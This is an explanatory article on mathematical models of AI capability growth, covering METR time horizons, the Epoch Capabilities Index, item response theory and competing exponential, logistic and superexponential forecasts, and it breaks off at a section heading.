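# Mathematical models of AI capability growth and what each implies for forecasting

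## How AI capability is measured and which growth curves are proposed

Researchers often forecast AI progress by fitting a mathematical curve to past test results and extending it. The results are for frontier models, meaning models that were among the most capable when they came out. Two widely used measures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Epoch AI, a research group, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The proposed curves range from growth that keeps slowing, through steady percentage growth, to growth that accelerates until the formula reaches infinity.

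Curves that fit past data about equally well can still place the same future event years apart. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results up to the model GPT-5.2, gives an example. Under steady exponential growth, by about September 2028 AI would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one month. Under a mildly accelerating curve, the date is November 2027. For a task that would take a person 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, so the gap grows from ten months to more than two and a half years. A curve that levels off almost never reaches either task length.

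### Why a percentage score runs out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as the percentage that a model gets right. A benchmark saturates when the best models all score near 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

The bottom of the scale causes the same trouble. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the more capable of the two. On WinoGrande, a far easier test, the later models o1 and o3 would both come out near the maximum. Neither test can register the difference between its pair. (The true limits are often a little inside 0% and 100%: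 guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below full marks.)

Because a benchmark has a maximum score, a curve through its scores must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. To track progress over many years, researchers need a scale that has no upper limit and can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

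### The item response model

Educational testing faced this problem long before AI did, because students who sit different exams still have to be compared. Its solution is the item response model, a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures. In its common two-parameter form it reads:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

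Here θ (theta) is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the task separates weak systems from strong ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. That chance approaches 100% as θ rises further above b, and 0% as θ falls further below it.

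For example, suppose ability rises by two units a year, from −4 to 4, on a benchmark with slope 1 and difficulty 0. The expected scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the scores would report a slow start, two years of rapid progress and then a plateau, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

A benchmark's slope also affects how much ability a model must gain to raise its score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at ranking models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it goes out of date sooner.

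The model does not fix the scale on which ability and difficulty are measured. Ho and colleagues explain that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale if the slopes shrink to match. The estimates therefore have meaning only when tied to something familiar. METR ties them to human working time, and Epoch AI ties them to a pair of well-known models.

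### The time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software work. In one task, which takes an expert 56 minutes, the expert receives data files and examples of the same data in another format, works out the conversion rules, and writes a program that applies them. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks of this length has a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes. One of the shortest tasks is a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands), while an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

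Nguyen and Fithian (2026) formally define the time horizon in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Let p(t) be the chance that a given AI solves a task that takes a person time t. Because p(t) falls as tasks get longer, it equals a chosen success rate q at only one task length, which is the q time horizon. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes, roughly the time a person needs to look up a fact.

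METR (2026) writes the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the AI's 50% time horizon, t is the human time for the task and β is a slope. This is the earlier item response formula with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. An ordinary item response model estimates difficulty from who passes and who fails, while METR uses measured human time. The *BRIDGE* framework (2026) combines the two approaches. It first estimates difficulty from AI results alone and then converts it into human time, which makes it possible to assign task lengths to benchmarks that nobody has timed.

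A time horizon is incomplete without its success rate, because METR's formula gives shorter horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. With β = 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of fifteen minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours, because the human times come from skilled contractors who had no prior knowledge of the project. The fair comparison is a new hire on a self-contained job. A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

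A model's success rate can also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it was estimated to succeed half the time, was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The suite itself limits the length of tasks it can include, because people must build and time the long ones. METR later enlarged it to 228 tasks, and in November 2026 added far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

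### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the item response model to combine scores from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ability θ is the ECI, b is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and the item response model predicts the AI model's score on that benchmark.

Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be placed on one scale if those sets overlap. Suppose an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and a new model on B and C. The results on B show how far apart the two models are, and their other results then show how much harder C is than A, although no model was tested on both. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in this way. They assume that one number can represent a model's general capability. They know this isn't strictly true, since some models are better at code and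 others at images, but they accept it for simplicity.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI's unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 therefore means halfway between those two models, and has no meaning apart from such comparisons. Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum. The essay *General capability* disputes that the intervals can be read this way. The ECI draws on a much wider range of tests than the time horizon does, but its unit is harder to picture than an hour of work.

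Neither measure has a growth curve built into it, because METR and Epoch AI estimate each model's ability without using its release date. The dates are used only afterwards, to plot the estimates against time.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling time

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, rather than to equal amounts as an ordinary scale does, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as wide as the step from 8 hours to 16. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings starting from 1, so it is 0 for 1, 1 for 2, 2 for 4 and 3 for 8.

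An AI time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months would reach 2 hours after six months, 4 after a year and 16 after two years. These points curve steeply upwards on an ordinary chart, but they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart because each half-year adds one doubling.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, here six months. It is constant only under exponential growth, so for any other curve a quoted doubling time applies only at one moment. If the horizon instead grew by one hour every six months, it would take six months to go from 1 hour to 2, a year to go from 2 to 4, and two years to go from 4 to 8.

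Small differences in doubling time add up. Growing from one hour to a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That takes about three years and eight months if each doubling takes six months, but two and a half years if each takes four.

Logarithms also explain why the same progress can be called linear or exponential, depending on which quantity is plotted. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI observed that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, an ECI rising steadily by ten points a year would correspond to a time horizon that doubles twice a year, so the same models would show linear growth on one chart and exponential growth on the other.

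### The candidate curves

In the table, y is the quantity that grows, for instance the time horizon in hours, and t is time in years. The other letters are constants that a researcher chooses to fit the curve as closely as possible to the data. In the invented example in the last column, every curve starts at one hour and reaches two hours after a year.

| Curve | Formula | How the growth rate behaves | Ceiling or end date | Hours in years 0, 1, 2, 3 |
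|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | y = A + k·ln(1 + t) | Yearly gains shrink towards zero | Neither | 1, 2, 2.6, 3 |
| Linear | y = A + kt | Same gain every year, so a falling percentage rate | Neither | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Exponential | y = A·exp(kt) | Constant percentage rate, with a doubling time of ln 2 / k | Neither | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))) | Percentage rate close to r early on, half of r at t₀, then towards zero | Ceiling at K | 1, 2, 3.6, 5.6 (if K is 10) |
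| Double exponential | y = A·exp(c·exp(kt)) | Percentage rate itself grows exponentially | Neither | 1, 2, 8, 128 |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(T − t)ⁿ | Percentage rate is n/(T − t), which rises without limit | End date at T | 1, 2, then infinite in year 2 (if n is 1) |

The logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, begins to slow at its inflection point t₀, halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. The same function appeared above as σ, where it relates an AI's chance of success to its ability, and that relationship holds however ability changes over time. Used as a growth curve, the function describes capability over time and implies that capability itself is approaching a limit.

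Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves are both superexponential, but a double exponential is finite on every date, while a hyperbolic curve is singular, meaning it reaches infinity on a definite date. This difference matters for forecasting because no measured quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing reality by that date at the latest.

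Other curves accelerate more mildly. In the opening example's accelerating curve, the logarithm of the time horizon is a quadratic function of time, so the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount each year. The same reanalysis also used a power law, in which the logarithm grows in proportion to time raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, a larger one gives superexponential growth, and a smaller one gives growth slower than exponential.

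Taking the logarithm of a quantity changes some of these curves to a slower type. A double exponential becomes an exponential (up to an additive constant), an exponential becomes a straight line, and a straight line becomes a logarithmic curve. A logistic curve still levels off, and a hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity at T.

Some accounts of AI progress use a series, a sum of infinitely many terms, instead of a function of time. In a geometric series, each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the total is finite if that multiple is below one, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. In a slowly divergent series, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., the terms also shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

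The terms of a series can describe either the size of successive gains or the time between them. Shrinking terms mean slowing progress in the first case and acceleration in the second. If yearly gains shrink geometrically, capability approaches a ceiling; if they shrink like the terms of a slowly divergent series, capability rises ever more slowly but eventually passes any given level. The hyperbolic and double exponential examples in the table use waiting times. In the hyperbolic example, the doublings take twelve months, then six, then three, a geometric series that fits infinitely many doublings into two years. In the double exponential example, they take twelve months, then about seven, five and four. These times also shrink, but their sum has no limit, so the curve remains finite at every date.

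## The view that capability grows exponentially

The case for exponential growth rests mainly on METR's time horizons. When METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. The argument for extending the line is that it has held since 2019, while horizons grew from seconds to many hours. METR does not derive the trend from a theory of how AI improves.

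### From task attempts to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research problems, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these because even the shortest HCAST tasks were too long to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3.

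People then attempted the tasks more than 800 times, for a total of 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 HCAST tasks. They rated every RE-Bench problem at eight hours and counted an AI as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

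Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. METR converted the results into successes and failures, then used logistic regression to fit its formula for the chance of success, which gave each model's horizon h and slope β. METR gave similar tasks less weight, because a model that can build a small crossword can probably build a larger one. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its group, so four crossword tasks together count as two.

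The last step is an ordinary straight-line fit:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. GPT-2, from early 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years. The line through all 12 frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months. To test how much this depended on the particular tasks, Kwa and colleagues resampled the groups, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. In 95% of the resamples, the doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days.

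METR also tried other curves and found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It set the logistic curve aside because, as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, tiny changes in the data move the curve's estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but it doesn't show whether a ceiling exists. The comparison with the hyperbolic curve is also limited because it excludes the models released soon afterward, which made growth look faster.

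### Why the slope is more certain than the points

The horizon of any single model is quite uncertain. METR has more confidence in the doubling time, because most of the error is common to all models. If the tasks are easier for AI than their lengths suggest, every model's horizon will be overestimated by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error would shift the date of a milestone by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 207 days per doubling.

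An outside reanalysis supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

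An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would change the slope of the line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa and colleagues also note that they time only successful attempts. People often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks, so the recorded lengths probably leave out many slower workers. Nguyen and Fithian found a kink between about two and 30 minutes in the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. As models pass through that range, their measured horizons could grow faster or slower even if the pace of AI improvement did not change.

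Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend depended on particular data. They fitted a line to the results for models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the very short SWAA tasks, and found that extending it backwards agreed with the earlier record. The horizon at an 80% success rate was four to six times shorter than at 50%, but it doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

METR again found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench underestimated how long the easy tasks take, which would make the older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. Even so, the comparison suggests that a trend found on one set of tasks is more likely to stay exponential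 on another than to keep the same doubling time.

### How the estimated doubling time fell

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain, and they suggested that growth had sped up in 2024. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the trend of doubling every seven months and finds all four one to three months ahead. Three months on that trend lengthens the horizon by about a third, which is much less than the uncertainty for a single model, but all four models deviate in the same direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

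METR revised its estimates in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and corrected 53, which left 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The new suite made growth since 2023 look faster. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, while raising GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new mix of tasks, which probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

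METR did not retest the models from before 2023. When it combined their old estimates with the new ones, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, the same as just before the revision. The points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the recent trend is steeper than the early one.

METR next revised its estimates on November 20, 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on abilities that matter for AI research. METR needed new tasks because most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, and since May it had labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information,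 reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The exponential trend applies to work that a computer can check, and Newsroom America notes that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
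|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The growth figures in the last column follow from the doubling times. METR's January estimates all come from the same set of measurements, but they range from less than fourfold to seventeenfold growth a year, depending on the starting year chosen.

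### Why growth might stay exponential

One explanation is that the inputs to AI grow exponentially. Suppose the horizon h depends on an input I, such as effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), through a power law, and that the input grows at a constant rate g:

h = c·I^γ and I = I₀·exp(gt), so h = c·I₀^γ·exp(γgt)

The horizon then also grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/(γg). For example, if the input has to quadruple to double the horizon, and companies quadruple it every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. If they need fourteen months to quadruple the input, the horizon's doubling time is fourteen months.

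Inputs have grown exponentially for long stretches. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train AI doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. But the exponential view also requires both the growth rate g and the exponent γ to stay constant. For g to stay constant, the combined growth from spending, chip production and algorithms must continue at the same rate. For γ to stay constant, the tenth doubling of the horizon must take the same multiple of inputs as the first. Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on computing power might slow the trend, while training models to act as agents, and later using AI to automate AI research, were more likely to speed it up.

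The other explanation is a succession of new techniques. Each technique may bring large gains at first and then stop helping, but capability can keep rising steadily if the next one arrives in time. Suppose each technique multiplies the horizon by eight over 21 months and then adds nothing more. If a new one starts every 21 months, the horizon doubles three times in each period, or once every seven months on average.

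Some evidence points to distinct improvements of this kind. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of its failures and eight of GPT-4's. The failures are not strictly comparable, since o1 succeeded on more tasks and so failed on harder ones. Fixing one weakness had exposed another, and a steady trend requires developers to keep finding fixes at about the same rate.

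Neither explanation implies a doubling time of seven months, or of any other particular length. Under both, the rate can change when inputs grow at a different pace or a technique turns out to be unusually productive. They mostly support the weaker claim that growth will look exponential as long as conditions stay much the same.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, used the exponential trend to forecast time horizons at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

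Within weeks METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although the model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because a logistic regression locates the 50% point well only when a model fails many of the longest tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

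By late November the reported horizon was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was at the upper edge of her January range and well below her revised guess, with only a few weeks of the year left. She was right that her first forecast was too cautious, but she seems to have overcorrected. The comparison is loose because METR had since changed the tasks and "about a working week" is a rounded figure.

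Her January mistake was mostly in the rate of her exponential curve, because she gave too much weight to the years before 2024, when horizons doubled more slowly. Kwa and colleagues' forecast also depends heavily on which years are used. The trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for AI reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The trend for 2024 and 2025 alone moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but it rested on only seven models and they had little confidence in it. That shorter trend now looks closer to the truth. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, one month is about two doublings away, which means mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months and early 2028 if each takes seven.

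Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful for much longer tasks. Debugging one program is hard to divide among several people, but a software project of many months is usually a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate, they might make progress on projects of any size. Their time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding could itself take two months. If it works even in part, the time horizon could depart from its exponential trend while the underlying progress continues as before.

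### Whether a faster exponential is still an exponential

Defenders of the exponential view can say that growth had one constant rate until about 2024 and has had a higher one since. On a logarithmic chart, this is a straight line with one bend. But a chain of straight segments can imitate any accelerating curve. The bend also makes the model more complicated. A plain exponential has two constants, a starting level and a rate, and the bend adds a second rate and the date of the change. That makes four, while the mildly accelerating quadratic curve has three. If researchers choose the date of the bend after looking at the data, they need an independent reason to believe in it.

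Reinforcement learning may explain the recent faster growth. A model trained this way attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Most of METR's tasks can be checked this way. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, puts recent growth at about ten times a year and expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. A method that uses 1% of a company's computing power can grow a hundredfold even if the total stays fixed, but after that it can grow only as fast as the total does. On this account, growth should return to an exponential with a doubling time closer to the old one.

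The record for 2026 offers a rough test of these trends. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised suite. METR's trend since 2019 predicts that the best model a year later would reach about 19 hours, while the trend since 2023 predicts 37 hours and the trend since 2024 predicts 93. The reported horizon of a working week is closest to the trend since 2023. So growth in 2026 stayed above the long-run rate but seems to have been slower than the rate measured since 2024.

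That only weakly favours a faster exponential over strong acceleration. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and starting from 170 minutes, even the fastest of these trends would have reached only about 49 hours. The new tasks make the comparison even less precise. Mild acceleration would be very hard to notice over a single year.

For forecasting, why the growth rate changed matters more than how many times it changed. If it changed because companies moved computing power into a productive method, it should settle, since they can do so only once for each method. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI is speeding up AI research. If so, each better model could shorten the wait for the next. An exponential with a higher rate would then describe only a short stretch of a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, and the 3.6-month doubling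 time would be out of date soon after METR measured it.

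## The view that growth is levelling off

The first half of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could also be the start of a logistic curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. METR had found that logistic curves put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's first version appeared. They conclude that progress is levelling off or perhaps linear.

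### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

A single logistic curve treats AI progress as one process. Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part model, in which base capability comes from the underlying language model and reasoning capability comes from later training that teaches it to work through a problem at length. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the model multiplies them:

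capability = b(d) × r(d)

Here b is base capability, r is reasoning capability and d is the release date. Because b and r are multiplied, doubling either doubles the result.

The fitted curve for base capability bends on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The curve for reasoning bends on 6 June 2026. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and reasoning then produced most of the gains that METR measured. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens while METR's curve keeps climbing.

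The single curve and the two-part model describe the same history, but their last bends are exactly a year apart, a first sign that the data only loosely determine when that bend occurs.

### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues support the two-part model with a theorem about any number of logistic curves, all equally steep, whose inflection points follow one another at a regular distance α:

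f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · ... · σ(x − kα)

The product of several S-shaped curves provably grows like e^(kx) before the first curve approaches its bend, and it continues to rise by large multiples as the curves bend one after another. Once the last curve reaches its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold. A long run of rapid growth can therefore end soon after the last curve bends.

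Suppose three techniques each double their contribution every year until they near an inflection point, in years 4, 8 and 12 respectively. The product of the three contributions is about 0.01% of its ceiling in year 4, 3% in year 8, 47% in year 12 and 94% in year 16. In year 12, an ordinary chart shows seventeenfold growth over the previous four years, even though the product has little more than one doubling left.

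On a logarithmic chart, though, the same person would have had plenty of warning. The product grows about eightfold a year while all three techniques are improving, fourfold once one has stopped, and twofold when only one is left, so the line gets flatter each time a technique stops improving. Any product of logistic curves flattens like this, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the rates of its parts. The product can look exponential for a while, but its percentage growth rate can never rise.

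METR's trend sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. A product of S-curves can match that acceleration only if reasoning is a multiplier that stays at one until someone invents the technique and then rises towards a limit. This is a sensible way to describe a new technique, but the theorem does not cover this case.

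### Errors in hours and errors in doublings

METR disagrees with Ge and colleagues about the inflection point partly because they penalise errors differently. METR fits its trend line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their single logistic curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself.

If a curve predicts double the true horizon for two models, one with a horizon of 2 minutes and one with a horizon of 2 hours, it misses by 2 minutes and 120 minutes. The squared errors are 4 and 14,400, so the miss at 2 hours counts 3,600 times as much. Measured in logarithms, each miss is one doubling, so the two count equally.

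A fit in raw hours therefore takes nearly all of its shape from the newest models. Its estimate for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, could be wrong by a factor of ten and barely affect the overall error. This is reasonable if the number of hours is what matters. But exponential growth means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, and a fit that gives almost no weight to the years from 2019 to 2023 is a poor test of whether it did.

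The newest models in that fit also came out too close together to reveal a bend. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate at the inflection point is half its early rate, so the doubling time around June 2025 should have been about twice the earlier one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures from that summer as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. From o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, these figures give a doubling time of about 200 days, no slower than the long-run trend. However, the revised version of METR's time-horizon paper gives o3 110 minutes, and that change alone raises the doubling time to almost a year, roughly what the logistic curve predicts.

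Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They compare the rival models by mean squared error in hours, but say the comparison is unfair because each model comes from a different fitting method. The two-part model, for instance, works directly from the AIs' successes and failures on tasks. They also score every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours their own models because those have more adjustable constants than METR's line. They call it plausible that capabilities multiply, but say this assumption needs substantial testing. They would have liked to split progress into more than two parts, but they know too little about how the leading models are made. They offer the result as a credible alternative to the exponential and say later data should decide which forecasts were better.

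### The implied ceiling and the horizons of 2026

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the single curve's ceiling is twice its value on 6 June 2025. METR's figures for o3 and Grok 4, which came out on either side of that date, suggest that value was between one and a half and two hours, which puts the ceiling at three to four hours. Doubling GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes gives a more generous ceiling of about four and a half hours, because GPT-5 came out two months after that date.

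Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, was the next model to challenge that limit. METR originally estimated its horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, a figure quoted in *how to game the metr plot*. METR's revised task suite of January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, which raises the limit too, so a fair comparison has to use figures from the same suite.

| Model and suite | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Twice GPT-5's horizon |
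|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 7 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised suite | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 7 h 8 min |

Opus 4.6 is some evidence against the curve, unlike Opus 4.5. Its central estimate is well above the seven-hour ceiling, although the bottom of its interval is below it. METR also warned in May 2026 about estimates above 16 hours, which it would have had little reason to do if no model could exceed seven.

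The November 2026 results leave much less room for doubt. Faisal reports a task length of one working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than five times the generous ceiling. That figure is uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, but the error would have to be very large to bring it under the ceiling. Dividing by 2.3, the factor ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in human times, still leaves 17 hours.

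METR's way of measuring difficulty should, if anything, have made growth appear to level off. Nguyen and Fithian found a kink between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks get only slightly harder for AI as they get longer. The best models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so if AI had improved at a constant rate, measured growth should have slowed afterwards. Instead, the time horizon rose from about two hours to about forty in little more than a year.

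The two-part model is harder to refute because its last bend comes a year later. Base capability was probably close to its limit by June 2026, which makes the ceiling for the whole product about twice its value at that time. That value was still near METR's exponential. Extending the exponential from GPT-5's original horizon to early July 2026 gives about 7 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and about 13 if it doubles every 131 days. The ceiling would then be between 14 and 26 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon fits under that ceiling. A horizon of a working week would exceed it, but for this model, the new measurements would only need to be too high by a factor of 1.5 to 3 to explain the difference.

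The pace of growth is a greater problem for the two-part model. Five months after the last inflection point, doublings should have been taking far longer than before and should soon have stopped, but Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An error that lengthened every AI model's horizon by the same factor would not change that figure. The figure could still be misleading if METR fitted it mostly to models from before June, so measurements of the models released in 2027 will be a better test.

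Ge and colleagues retitled the work for the conference and presented it as a position paper instead of a note. They also added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The abstract of *Position* still places the single curve's inflection point in the past.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

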